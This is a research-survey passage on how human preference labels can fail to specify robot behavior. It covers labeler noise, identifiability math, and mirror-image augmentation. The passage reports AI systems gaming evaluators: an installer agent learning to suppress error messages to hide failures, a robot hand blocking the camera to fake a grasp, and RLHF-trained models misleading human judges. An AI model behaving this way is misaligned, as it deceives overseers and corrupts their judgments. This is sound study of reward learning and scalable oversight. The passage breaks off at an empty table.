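Human labels sometimes match a known reward less often than random guesses would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined two sets of human labels for clips of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one set and 55% in the other. The paper describes this labeling as exceptionally noisy, but people who guessed would be wrong only about half the time. Unless the higher error rates are due to chance, people tended to prefer the clips with lower returns, perhaps because they valued something else or misread the clips in the same way.

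On other tasks, replacing scripted labels with human ones makes little difference to how well the trained policy performs. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made this change on seven datasets, and the average score fell from 78.6 to 75.5. On four robot-arm tasks, labeled by four people with no background in robotics, the scores changed by less than two points. The largest drop was from 108.1 to 90.8, on a dataset of a two-legged walker. A one-legged hopper scored slightly better with human labels.

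The choice of labeler may have mattered so little there because opening a door or a drawer produces an obvious result. As with Metcalf and colleagues' first round, though, similar policies are not evidence that the labels were accurate. Researchers often collect human labels to compare training methods rather than to test the labelers. In *PAWS* (2026), for example, ten non-authors labeled 500 pairs for each of two robot-arm tasks.

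### Comparing finished robot policies

People agree more when they compare whole attempts at a task. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked three people to compare 200 pairs of robot videos from a standard simulated benchmark and 200 pairs from a simulation of the researchers' own two-armed robot. The evaluators had to choose one video in each pair. All three chose the same one in 78.5% of the benchmark pairs and 80% of the two-armed robot pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. These rates correspond to a kappa of a little over 0.7.

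About a third of the pairs showed one success and one failure, which should be easy to judge. Even if the evaluators were unanimous on all of those, they must also have been unanimous on at least 68% of the pairs in which both attempts succeeded or both failed. Their written criteria, which were smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force, probably helped them agree. Pairs with the same outcome had no answer key, so the figures measure agreement rather than accuracy.

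*Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) reports another study of successful attempts. Ten people compared robot movements derived from videos of human hands with movements a person produced by steering the robot. They did not know which was which. They preferred the movements derived from video in 70% of comparisons, or 80% excluding ties. Evaluators can evidently see differences in quality between two successful attempts.

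Expertise does not guarantee high agreement. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), eight experts in computer vision, machine learning and robotics chose between two generated videos of a robot, with a reference video also shown. Their agreement (kappa) was only about 0.4. However, they were judging how well the videos were generated, not how well the robot behaved.

Evaluators' written reasons give some idea of what they notice. Evaluators in a study by Atreya and colleagues wrote that a robot needed several attempts, hesitated, moved sluggishly, dropped an object too soon or was distracted by other objects. Most of these faults last for seconds or change the course of the task. In a study by Jangir and colleagues, having to explain their choices also made crowdworkers' labels more accurate.

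Jangir and colleagues also required workers to get at least eight right out of ten pairs of videos with known answers. Someone guessing at random would pass only about 5% of the time, so the quiz should exclude most people who are not paying attention. But the researchers deliberately chose pairs with clear differences, so a worker could pass easily and still miss a subtle difference.

### The same behavior, scored differently

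Evaluators can also be inconsistent with themselves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analyzed feedback from 50 people who watched agents learn three simple games. They rated the agent continuously from −1 to 1 as it played, for five or ten minutes per game, instead of comparing clips.

Ji and Chen used an image-recognition model to find short stretches of play that looked alike but occurred at least 100 time steps apart. The same person had given very different scores to some stretches that looked nearly identical. The inconsistency was clearer in two games that involved searching than in a bowling game.

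They attribute this to shifting standards. An evaluator may reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to go straight to the goal. That is plausible, but each stretch contained only three images, and moments that look identical can deserve different scores. For example, walking into a room is useful the first time but wasteful if the agent has just searched it. Evaluators may also have reacted late or stopped paying attention. The experiment therefore shows that scores depend on more than what is visible in a short clip, but it doesn't show that people misperceived the clips.

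Ji and Chen turned the scores into preference labels to reduce the effect of shifting standards. They compared only scores given within the same five seconds and counted small differences as ties. Agents trained on these labels did better than agents trained on the raw scores when the feedback came from the 15 evaluators who had done best on cognitive tests. With all 50 evaluators, the advantage disappeared in one game, but combining the whole group's judgments restored it. Showing two clips on the same screen has a similar benefit because the evaluator applies one standard to both, although that standard may still change between pairs.

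### Failing to notice a changed choice

Asking evaluators to confirm their answers may not catch many mistakes. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose one of two things, the experimenter secretly gives them the other, and many then explain why they chose the one they were given. Wu (2026) tried this in *Aligning to Illusions* with the kind of comparison developers use to train language models.

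Fifty people each read 20 pairs of short written answers from an AI system and chose the one they thought was better. In four trials, they then saw the answer they had rejected, presented as their choice, and were asked to justify it. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of these trials, and 39 of the 50 reported none of the four.

The experiment used text, so applying its result to videos of robots is a guess. It also doesn't show that people couldn't tell the two answers apart when they chose, because it tested whether they remember and defend a choice. Only one answer was on screen when they wrote their justification, and some justifications even described the answer the person had originally chosen.

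After an evaluator chooses between two clips, showing both again would be a better check for reporting errors than replaying only the chosen one. Suppose an evaluator prefers the left-handed handover but presses the wrong key. If the next screen replays only the right-handed clip and asks why it was better, the evaluator may well praise its smooth movement and leave the mistake uncorrected.

Wu also trained reward models for text after deliberately reversing 30% of the labels. When the reversed labels belonged to the pairs with the clearest differences, the models still worked fairly well. When they belonged to the closest pairs, the models were almost useless, even though the two options in each of those pairs were nearly equal in worth. If the same is true for videos, evaluators make most of their mistakes on the pairs where mistakes do the most damage.

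### No direct test of mirror images

None of these studies tested mirror-image behavior directly, and many of their tasks could not have done so usefully. For example, the simulated walker moves in a flat side view, so mirroring a clip reverses the walker's direction, which anyone would notice. The robot used by Wang and colleagues has two arms, but their criteria gave evaluators no reason to prefer one hand to the other.

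The closest example is informal. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* mentions that researchers have used human preferences to teach a robot to lift its left leg. This indicates that people can convey which side they want through their labels, but it doesn't show how often they label incorrectly.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple study. They could record a symmetrical robot in a simulator, mirror its movements, ask people which clip shows the robot using its left hand, and check the answers against the simulator's log. They could film each pair from the front and from behind, and include pairs that differ in speed or smoothness for comparison. They should also ask some evaluators only which clip is better, after instructions that mention the hand once, because that is closer to how people label clips in practice. For now, the nearest estimates for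 the handover come from the Bergen test, which uses line drawings of people.

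## What preference labels can and cannot specify

How much preference labels can teach an agent about left and right depends on how often evaluators notice which hand it uses. Nobody has measured this rate for videos of robots, but we can use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate what the labels would convey at any given rate.

### If nobody registers the difference

Take A, the left-handed handover, B, its mirror image, and C, any other clip. If A and B leave evaluators with the same impression, they will choose A over C exactly as often as they choose B over C. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula turns these choices into a difference in score:

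R(A) − R(C) = ln[P(A ≻ C) / P(C ≻ A)]

Suppose evaluators choose A over C 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. A and B then each score 1 point more than C, so they have the same score. When evaluators compare A and B directly, they guess, and the even split also implies equal scores. More labels give better estimates of the 73% and the 50%, but they can't separate A from B, however much the evaluators care about the hand.

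The labels do not identify the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which rewards remain possible after an unlimited number of labels. If evaluators see everything and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, their choices determine the return of every complete run, except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't change which policy is best. If evaluators can't tell A from B, their choices leave the difference between A and B unknown, and that difference does affect which policy is best. The paper also notes that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. That would be true of most handovers, since either hand will do, but at this workbench the right hand has to stay clean.

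Unlimited labels would produce equal scores. A real project has few labels, and its reward model usually receives the robot's joint positions, so it can score the two arms differently even if evaluators can't tell them apart. If evaluators guess on 100 pairs like A and B, a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 occurs about 37% of the time. A 55–45 split produces a gap of 0.20 between the two arms' scores, and which arm scores higher is random.

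### If evaluators sometimes notice

Now suppose evaluators notice the hand in a fraction q of comparisons. When they notice, they always choose A. Otherwise they guess, and half of the guesses are correct. The probability of a correct label is

p = q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

and the fitted gap between A and B is ln[p/(1 − p)]. The last column of the table shows how many labels of A–B pairs it takes for a 95% chance that the majority is right. Except at high values of q, this is about 2.7(1 − q²)/q², so halving the rate of noticing roughly quadruples the number of labels.

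| Share of comparisons in which evaluators notice (q) | Correct labels (p) | Fitted gap in reward | Labels needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.02 | About 27,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.20 | About 270 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.10 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 2.94 | 1 |

In a project with 900 labels, most pairs will differ in something other than the hand. If only a tenth of the pairs differ in the hand and q is 0.1, the majority label on those 90 pairs has about an 83% chance of being right.

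The fitted gap reflects how often people notice the hand, not how much it matters to them. In this example, everyone who notices the hand bases their choice on it, yet the gap is only 0.20 when q is 0.1. Skalse and colleagues stress that the size of a difference in reward can be inferred from comparisons only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula, in which people make more mistakes on pairs that are closer in worth. Here the mistakes come from failing to notice the hand, which doesn't depend on its worth.

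Guessing is a large part of why so many labels are needed. If evaluators who don't notice the hand say so instead of guessing, every remaining label is correct. One label is then enough to show which hand is better, and at q = 0.1, 29 pairs give a 95% chance of getting at least one. If the program counts the other answers as ties, the fitted gap is still 0.20, because a tie counts as half a choice for each clip. If it leaves them out as "can't tell", the gap can grow much larger. Letting evaluators say they didn't notice works only if they realize that they have missed something. An evaluator who sees two good handovers may choose one for its smoothness and never think of the hand.

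### How many judgments a small improvement needs

A correct majority is a low standard of evidence, because the people running the study don't know that it is correct. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many judgments it takes to show that one system really is better than another. If people prefer the better system with probability ½ + δ, a study needs about

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

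judgments to have a 90% chance of ruling out an even split at the usual 5% significance level. When 55% of choices favor the better system, δ is 0.05 and n is about 1,050, almost four times the 270 needed for a probably correct majority. The formula leaves out ties and assumes independent judgments, so it is a best case.

Differences this small are common. Lee examined 34 pairs of language models that had each received at least 200 judgments on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. δ was 0.10 or less in six of these pairs, in 14% of comparisons in a set of generated images, and in 41% of comparisons in a set of computer programs. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means the study was too small, not that the two systems are equally good. The same caution applies to comparisons of robot policies.

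Shared influences on evaluators can make the target impossible to reach. If each pair of judgments has correlation ρ, then n judgments are equivalent to only n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.001, even a million judgments are equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent ones, too few to reach the target when δ is 0.05. Lee found almost no correlation among people who judged answers to the same prompt on Chatbot Arena, but evaluators who all watch one recording from one camera have much more in common.

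Lee argues that the choice of test material matters more than the number of judgments. People's preferences between the same two models had about a third less variance across prompts on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, than on Chatbot Arena, where users write their own. However, the median margin (δ) was not larger on MT-Bench (0.29, compared with 0.32 on Chatbot Arena), so the evidence that careful selection makes small differences easier to detect is mixed.

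### How a small gap gets outweighed

A gap of 0.20 is enough to make the robot use its left hand if nothing else differs, because training favors whichever behavior scores even slightly higher. But the reward model also scores everything else that evaluators respond to. Suppose it adds 0.5 for a smoother handover. A smooth right-handed handover then scores 0.3 higher than a slightly jerky left-handed one. If evaluators had noticed the hand in 90% of comparisons, the gap would have been 2.94, and the left-handed handover would have scored higher despite being jerkier.

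The same reversal can happen within a single pair. Suppose B is a little smoother than A, and 62% of the evaluators who don't notice the hand choose B for that reason. If 10% of all evaluators notice the hand and choose A, then A receives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38, or about 44%, of the labels. The majority is wrong even though everyone who noticed the hand chose correctly, and collecting more labels would make a majority for B more likely.

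The more attractive the competing difference is, the more often people must notice the hand for A to win a majority. If a share q of people notice the hand and choose A, and a share s of the rest choose B, then q must be greater than 1 − 1/(2s). This threshold is 19% when s is 62%, and 44% when s is 90%. A program that mostly shows pairs differing in several ways therefore makes a rarely noticed difference harder to learn.

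### When the errors have a direction

Random errors mainly slow learning. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from those a noise-free evaluator would have given. The results followed the same trend as with perfect labels, though slightly less closely, probably because errors take more comparisons to average out. The errors came from the Bradley–Terry formula, so they fell mostly on close pairs and did not favor any kind of behavior.

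When a consistent bias makes most labels wrong, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 45% of labels are correct instead of 55%, the majority has a 95% chance of being wrong with 270 labels and more than a 99.9% chance with 1,000. For the silhouettes filmed from behind, the facing bias could make three quarters of the labels wrong, and the fitted gap would then be 1.10 in favor of the right hand.

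*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar result for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the direction of their bias determines the direction in which the trained model shifts, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model.

Guesses may not split evenly either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from incidental cues. In the two sets of text labels it analyzed, inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. For 18.6% of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether a text was harmful. An evaluator who can't see which hand the robot used may likewise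 favor the clip on one side of the screen. Randomizing the clips' positions turns that bias into random error, but doesn't correct a bias toward something in the clips themselves, such as the more familiar right-handed movement.

If the error rate is known, a program can correct for it. Suppose each label has the same probability ε of being reversed. The share of choices for A without errors would be

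(observed share − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

If evaluators notice the hand with probability q and guess otherwise, ε is (1 − q)/2 and the denominator, 1 − 2ε, equals q. When q is small, the correction magnifies the random error along with the signal, and at q = 0 it is undefined. If ε is above one half, the correction reverses the labels.

Finding ε is difficult. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which trains language models on labels with random reversals, assumes in its theory that the rate is known and in practice chooses the rate that works best on held-out data. That would not reveal a mistake that most evaluators share, because the held-out labels contain it too. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers groups in which some evaluators consistently give the reverse of the correct answer. Comparing evaluators can show who disagrees with whom, but it cannot determine the sign of the reward. If each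 label for the silhouettes had an unknown chance of reflecting a reversed view, deciding which group is right would require an outside fact, such as one clip in which the hand is known.

### Evaluators who fill in what they can't see

Evaluators who miss which hand the robot used may leave it out of their judgment, assume it was the correct hand, or suspect that it wasn't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of evaluators who see only part of what happens. After seeing a clip, the evaluator assigns a probability to each possible course of events. They value the clip at its average return, weighted by those probabilities, and choose between clips by the Bradley–Terry formula.

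Suppose a left-handed handover is worth 3 and a right-handed one 0. An evaluator who can't see the hand assumes an 80% chance that it was the left, so they value either handover at 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. This overestimates right-handed handovers by 2.4 and underestimates left-handed ones by 0.6. The standard method treats these valuations as correct, so with unlimited labels it trains the policy that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best policy.

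Lang and colleagues name two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than a reference policy, but the evaluator also overestimates it more. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the policy less than the reference policy, but the policy's true return is lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

They prove that at least one of the two must occur if the truly best policy isn't among the best-looking ones and training produces a worse policy. How good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but has a lower true return, so this difference must be larger for it, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

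The main example is an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. Installing a graphics driver earns 1 point. The agent can then try to install a second program, which earns 10 more points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages. If the installation then fails, the agent loses another point, but the failure leaves no trace in the log.

Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees no second program in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. A hidden failure has a return of −5 and stopping after the driver has a return of 1, so the evaluator values this log at their average, −2. A failure that is visible in the log gets its true value, −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks 2 points better than showing it, although it is actually 1 point worse, and the agent learns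 to suppress the messages.

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Suppose instead that the evaluator is 90% sure such a log conceals a failure, and the installation works only 10% of the time. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver and earn 1 point, but the evaluator values that log at −4.4. Openly trying to install the second program returns −2.5 on average, and the evaluator also values it at −2.5 on average. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator would suspect it of hiding a failure if it stopped.

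If left-handed and right-handed handovers look equally good, the theorem does not apply. The truly best policy is then one of the best-looking policies, though training does not favor it over the others. A small visible advantage changes this. If the right-handed handover is smoother by 0.1, the evaluator values it at 2.5 instead of 2.4, and training favors it even though its true return is 0.1 and the left-handed handover's is 3. This is deceptive inflation. Even though the robot has revealed nothing, it also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because evaluators no longer underestimate anything.

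A robot might instead hold its left hand up to the camera before each handover. The evaluator would then know which hand it is using and, if the gesture wastes time worth 0.3, would value the handover at 2.7. Training would favor the gesture over both ordinary handovers, so evaluators would get the hand they wanted but with an unnecessary delay.

### Can the evaluator compensate?

Lang and colleagues show that in some cases no way of choosing between the clips would help evaluators, even if they know what they can't see. Adapted to the workbench, their example lets the robot leave the screwdriver on the bench, hand it over with its right hand, or try to hand it over with its left. The left-handed attempt is the best choice, but it occasionally fails and leaves the screwdriver on the bench. A right-handed handover is worth no more than leaving the screwdriver there, and the evaluator can't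 tell the two handovers apart because the hand is out of view.

No pattern of labels makes the left-handed attempt score highest. If the evaluator favors handovers, using the right hand scores best because it never fails. If they favor the screwdriver ending up on the bench, the robot learns to leave it there. If they show no preference, every attempt scores the same.

Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent chooses its actions and how its environment works, and who reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, would value policies correctly on average. Such an evaluator could judge a policy without watching it. Real evaluators don't have this knowledge, but the result shows that what they know about the agent matters as well as what they see.

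### Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account

The standard method treats a label as a judgment of what the agent did. If a program had access to what the evaluator believed had happened, it could treat the label as a judgment of that instead. Lang and colleagues work out how much this would recover about the evaluator's preferences.

Suppose evaluators never see which hand the robot uses. When the screwdriver lies beside the robot's left arm, they are 90% confident that the robot used its left hand. When it lies in the middle, they are 50% confident. With the same values as before, they value the two kinds of handover at 2.7 and 1.5. A program that knows both confidence levels can divide the difference in value, 1.2, by the difference in confidence, 0.4. The result, 3, is the true value of using the left hand, provided the screwdriver's position has no value of its own. Lang and colleagues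 give a similar abstract example, in which two states always look alike but the evaluator's beliefs about them vary, and the labels still determine the reward.

If the evaluators were 50% sure in both cases, this calculation would fail. Making the left hand worth 1 point more and the right hand 1 point less would leave every valuation unchanged, so the labels would fit either version. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. A change to the return belongs to this set if some reward for individual states could produce it and it averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs. If zero is the only such change, unlimited labels determine the return up to a constant.

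In four tests on small installation problems with a simulated evaluator, the standard method never produced the best policy. A version given the evaluator's beliefs produced it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the labels in that case also fitted other rewards. They also describe a case in which some of the rewards that fit the labels lead to worse policies than the standard method does.

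The program also has to know the person's beliefs. If it assumed 60% confidence instead of 50% for the screwdriver in the middle, it would calculate the value of the left hand as 4 instead of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return. But they acknowledge that people don't form probabilities over everything that could have happened in a complex scene.

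*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes evaluators' beliefs in terms of features, the higher-level properties that people care about. Each feature has a value, and evaluators add up the values of the features they think are present. Suppose a robot hands someone a screwdriver, where the delivery is worth 2 and using the left hand adds 3. Evaluators who watch from a distance notice only the delivery and value every handover at 2. In a close-up, they also notice the left hand and value the handover at 5. The difference of 3 is the value of using the left hand. A program with access to the robot's joint data can then add 3 to every left-handed handover, including those filmed from a distance.

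Without the close-ups, the value of the left hand would never affect a label. Lang and Forré give an example with the same problem, in which the evaluator fails to detect a security flaw in computer code. They show that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the clips span, in the linear-algebra sense, the combinations of features that can occur. Evaluators can misjudge some clips, but the feature must affect what they believe about at least some of them.

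In another of their examples, an evaluator sees a hand and a button from below, and this view leaves some mirrored states unresolved. The feedback can determine the reward if we assume that mirror-image states are worth the same, because feedback about one state then also applies to its reflection. That assumption is sensible for pressing a button, but for the handover it would be the mistake we want to avoid, because it gives both hands the same value before anyone has labeled a clip.

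Lang and Forré suggest that future research use the internal representations of large pretrained models to approximate what evaluators believe, but this method is untested. For the handover, the representations would have to distinguish the robot's two hands, but the video models tested in *SOMA* were much less accurate on left hands than on right ones.

### How hard is the limit?

The limit is absolute only if evaluators perceive the two behaviors as identical in every comparison and the program learns about the difference from their labels alone, without modeling what the evaluators believed.

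Some pictures, such as silhouettes that could face either way, lack the information anyone would need to tell the behaviors apart, so better eyesight or more attention would not help.

Research on perception gives no reason to expect q = 0 for ordinary adults who watch clear video and know that the hand matters. If 88% of labels were correct, as the Bergen test results suggest for a front view, q would be 0.76 and the fitted gap about 2. Evaluators who don't know that the hand matters could notice it far less often. At q = 0.01 the difference can still be learned in principle, but not from 900 labels. A project of that size could pay for more labels or direct evaluators' attention to the hand.

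Even when q is zero, other information can supply what the labels lack. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either source alone if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. They also suggest collecting data in more than one environment. For the handover, a second workshop might have a clearer view or a task in which the choice of hand has visible consequences.

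*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes the effect geometrically. Each possible reward is a point in space whose coordinates are the weights it gives to the features, and each piece of feedback rules out all the points on one side of a flat boundary. If evaluators register the same features for both hands, every boundary is parallel to the axis for the hand's weight, so that weight could have any value. Feedback that does depend on the hand, such as a demonstration or a written rule, can limit the weight's possible values.

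Asking a question can have the same effect. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) analyzes agents that sometimes lack the information to know what a user wants. In those situations, an agent that never asks before acting keeps making errors at a steady rate. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the bound on the error rate, so five questions reduce it to 1 in 32. For the handover, "Which hand should the robot use?" might be enough, and an evaluator could answer it without watching any clips.

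## What agents learn when a difference goes unlabeled

Even if no label depends on which hand the robot uses, the robot has to use one. When neither hand earns more reward, the robot's choice can drift, depending on accidents such as its starting pose, its earlier training data, or a chance gap between the hands in the reward model. When one hand makes the task easier or scores higher for some unrelated reason, training moves toward that hand, whether or not people wanted it. This second case is called exploitation, though it doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

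Suppose evaluators overlook which arm an agent uses for a handover, and score a completed handover 2 and a failed one 0. If both arms succeed 90% of the time, each earns 1.8 on average, so the average scores favor neither arm. If the right arm succeeds 95% of the time and the left 85%, they earn 1.9 and 1.7, and training favors the right.

### How an accident becomes a habit

Drift seldom leaves an agent using both sides equally. Two hands earn the same reward only while the robot is equally skilled with both, and skill comes from practice. If the first few right-handed attempts happen to go well, the policy uses the right hand more, improves with it, and soon earns more reward by continuing to use it. *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain* (2022) describes this in a four-legged robot with a symmetrical body. The program chose the robot's target speeds at random,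 but once the robot moved better on one side, its advantage on that side grew.

*Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (Mittal, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) also reports that further training tends to magnify an asymmetry. The four-legged robot in the study can climb onto a box forward or backward, but policies usually learn only one direction. A robot with the box behind it may therefore turn around before climbing, which takes extra time and energy.

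*Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) describes the closest case to the handover. It studied a humanoid robot picking up an apple, with policies trained on human demonstrations instead of preference labels. From one starting pose, the robot repeatedly favored its right hand even when the apple was on its left. Jung and Park traced the preference to two joints in the right arm by exchanging joint angles between two poses. Average success rates can hide this problem if the robot does well from other poses. Adding demonstrations near one weak starting pose raised success there from 30% to 75%.

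To measure the preference before the robot grasped anything, they compared how much the policy told each side to move:

H = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L)

A_R and A_L are the average amounts of commanded movement on the right and left. H is close to 1 if only the right side moves and close to −1 if only the left does. Suppose H averages 0.6 when the apple is on the right and −0.2 when it is on the left. The mean, 0.2, is a bias toward the right hand. Half the difference, 0.4, measures how strongly the apple's position affects the choice of hand.

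Some apparent drift has a physical cause. Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, found asymmetries in standard simulated bodies. A two-legged walker had friction set to 1.9 for its left foot and 0.9 for its right, probably because of a typo. An agent trained with that body could have a real reason to use its feet differently.

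### Adding reflected copies

Engineers can counteract drift by adding mirrored copies of the agent's experience to its training data. Whenever a robot reaches with its right arm, for example, the program also records the mirrored movement with the left, so the robot trains equally on both arms.

To make a mirrored copy, the program swaps the readings from the left and right limbs and reverses the sign of some of the quantities that describe the movement. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules. With axes pointing forward, left and up, a velocity (v₁, v₂, v₃) becomes (v₁, −v₂, v₃), so a robot that drifts left while moving forward drifts right in the copy. Rates of rotation around the same axes follow the opposite rule, and (ω₁, ω₂, ω₃) becomes (−ω₁, ω₂, −ω₃). This turns a left turn into a right turn and leaves a forward pitch unchanged.

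The program also has to give the copy the correct reward. In Corrado and Hanna's catalog of reflections, the copy of the two-legged walker has its left and right legs swapped. The walker still moves forward, so its reward stays the same. From the side, the copy differs only in which leg is nearer the camera, and an evaluator could easily miss that.

For a four-legged body, their reflection swaps the front and back legs. This turns a forward run into a backward run, so the forward-progress part of the reward changes sign. If the program kept the original reward, the agent would learn that running backward is as good as running forward. The sign changes because the reflection is from front to back. When Zhen and colleagues reflect a similar four-legged body from left to right, its reward stays the same.

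*Reflex* uses a penalty to make the policy treat mirrored situations alike. With the PPO reinforcement learning algorithm, the penalty is the average of

‖π(gs) − gπ(s)‖²

where s is a situation, π(s) is the policy's action in it, and g reflects either one. The penalty is zero if the policy always responds to a mirrored situation with the mirrored action. A similar penalty applies to the agent's predictions of future reward.

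On three tasks with walkers and a four-legged body, PPO agents trained this way earned 24–35% more reward. Each average came from only five runs, which varied widely. With another algorithm and a different version of the method, the gains were 7–13%. Too strong a penalty made PPO training unstable. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments on four other tasks, adding reflected copies worked better than a penalty.

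In *MirrorDuo*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply reflection to robots that learn from camera images and human demonstrations. They flip the images, reflect the arm's positions and movements to match, and use mirrored copies for about half of each training batch. In one test, people showed a real robot arm how to pick up a plush toy on the right and put it in a bin on the left. The researchers then swapped the two sides and ran 30 trials of each version.

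| Demonstrations in the exchanged arrangement | Success with mirrored copies | Success without |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 3.3% |

Mirrored copies helped less when demonstrations were plentiful. In a few simulated tests, success fell by one to three percentage points, which could be chance. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that some copies conflict with the originals. For example, a person may turn the gripper clockwise in one situation, while a mirrored copy shows it turning counterclockwise in a nearly identical one. They expect mirrored movements to transfer directly to the other arm of a symmetrical two-armed robot. *RoboSTD* (2026) uses a similar idea to create two-armed training data from one-armed demonstrations.

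A perfectly symmetrical policy can leave a robot unable to take its first step. Mittal and colleagues describe a four-legged robot standing with its feet level. If the policy lifts the right front foot, symmetry requires it to lift the others too. Corballis similarly argued that a perfectly symmetrical person could not give b and d different names.

Zhen and colleagues offer a proof that, if reflection changes neither the reward nor the physics, at least one optimal policy chooses mirrored actions in mirrored situations. For policies that never choose at random, their proof assumes that reflection preserves an ordering of the possible actions, which is impossible when reflection swaps "use the left hand" and "use the right hand". A policy that chooses at random can be both symmetrical and optimal, but at a symmetrical workbench it would use each hand half the time.

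### When reflection erases a wanted difference

Reflected copies help when both versions of a behavior are equally good, but they do harm when only one is good, as in the handover. Suppose every evaluator notices which hand is used and labels A, the left-handed handover, as better than B, the right-handed one. Reflection swaps the hands in both videos, so the copied label ranks the right hand first. If the program copies every label, exactly half favor each hand, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of zero. The reward model then learns no preference between the hands, just as if no evaluator had noticed the difference.

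The same thing can happen later, when the policy trains on an accurate reward model. If a left-handed handover scores 3 and its reflected copy keeps that score, the policy learns that the right hand also earns 3. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) requires a reward that stays the same under reflection and warns that inconsistent reflections of an agent's skills produce contradictory training signals.

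Engineers can preserve a difference between left and right by mirroring its cause along with the movement. In *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018), an animated character carries a heavy object on its right and moves more vigorously on its left to compensate. Training encouraged symmetrical actions but still allowed this gait, because the mirrored situation has the load on the other side. *Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning* (2025) treats the mirrored situation as a separate task, so a four-legged robot's experience with a failed left front knee also trains it to handle a failed right front knee.

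Written instructions can also label the difference. When *Green-VLA* (2026) mirrors a humanoid's demonstrations, it also swaps the words "left" and "right" in the task descriptions. "Use the left hand" becomes "use the right hand", so the instruction still matches the movement.

At the workbench, the robot has to keep its right hand clean, so it works with its left. The reflected copy swaps the hands. If the robot's observations include which hand must stay clean, it learns the same rule from both versions, which is to use the other hand. If only the evaluators know which hand must stay clean, the copy contradicts the original, because the two show the robot using different hands in what it observes as the same situation.

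### The hand that only seemed to grasp

In the 2017 project on learning from human comparisons, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it held its hand in front of the object and blocked the camera's view. Evaluators saw what looked like a successful grasp and rewarded it.

A real grasp requires the robot to control its fingers and their distance from the object, while blocking the view only requires it to be in roughly the right position. If the two look equally good, training will favor whichever the robot achieves more reliably, which was presumably blocking the view. This result fits Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation.

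OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The company didn't say how often the false grasp occurred or how many evaluators accepted it. The example shows that an agent can learn to exploit a blind spot in a camera view, but not how common this is.

### Better at persuading, but not more correct

More detailed evidence comes from text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a language model's mistakes harder to notice. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

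The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. People then judged answers to 250 questions and solutions to 250 programming problems, without knowing which came from before training and which from after.

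| Result | Questions, judgments of arguments | Questions, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
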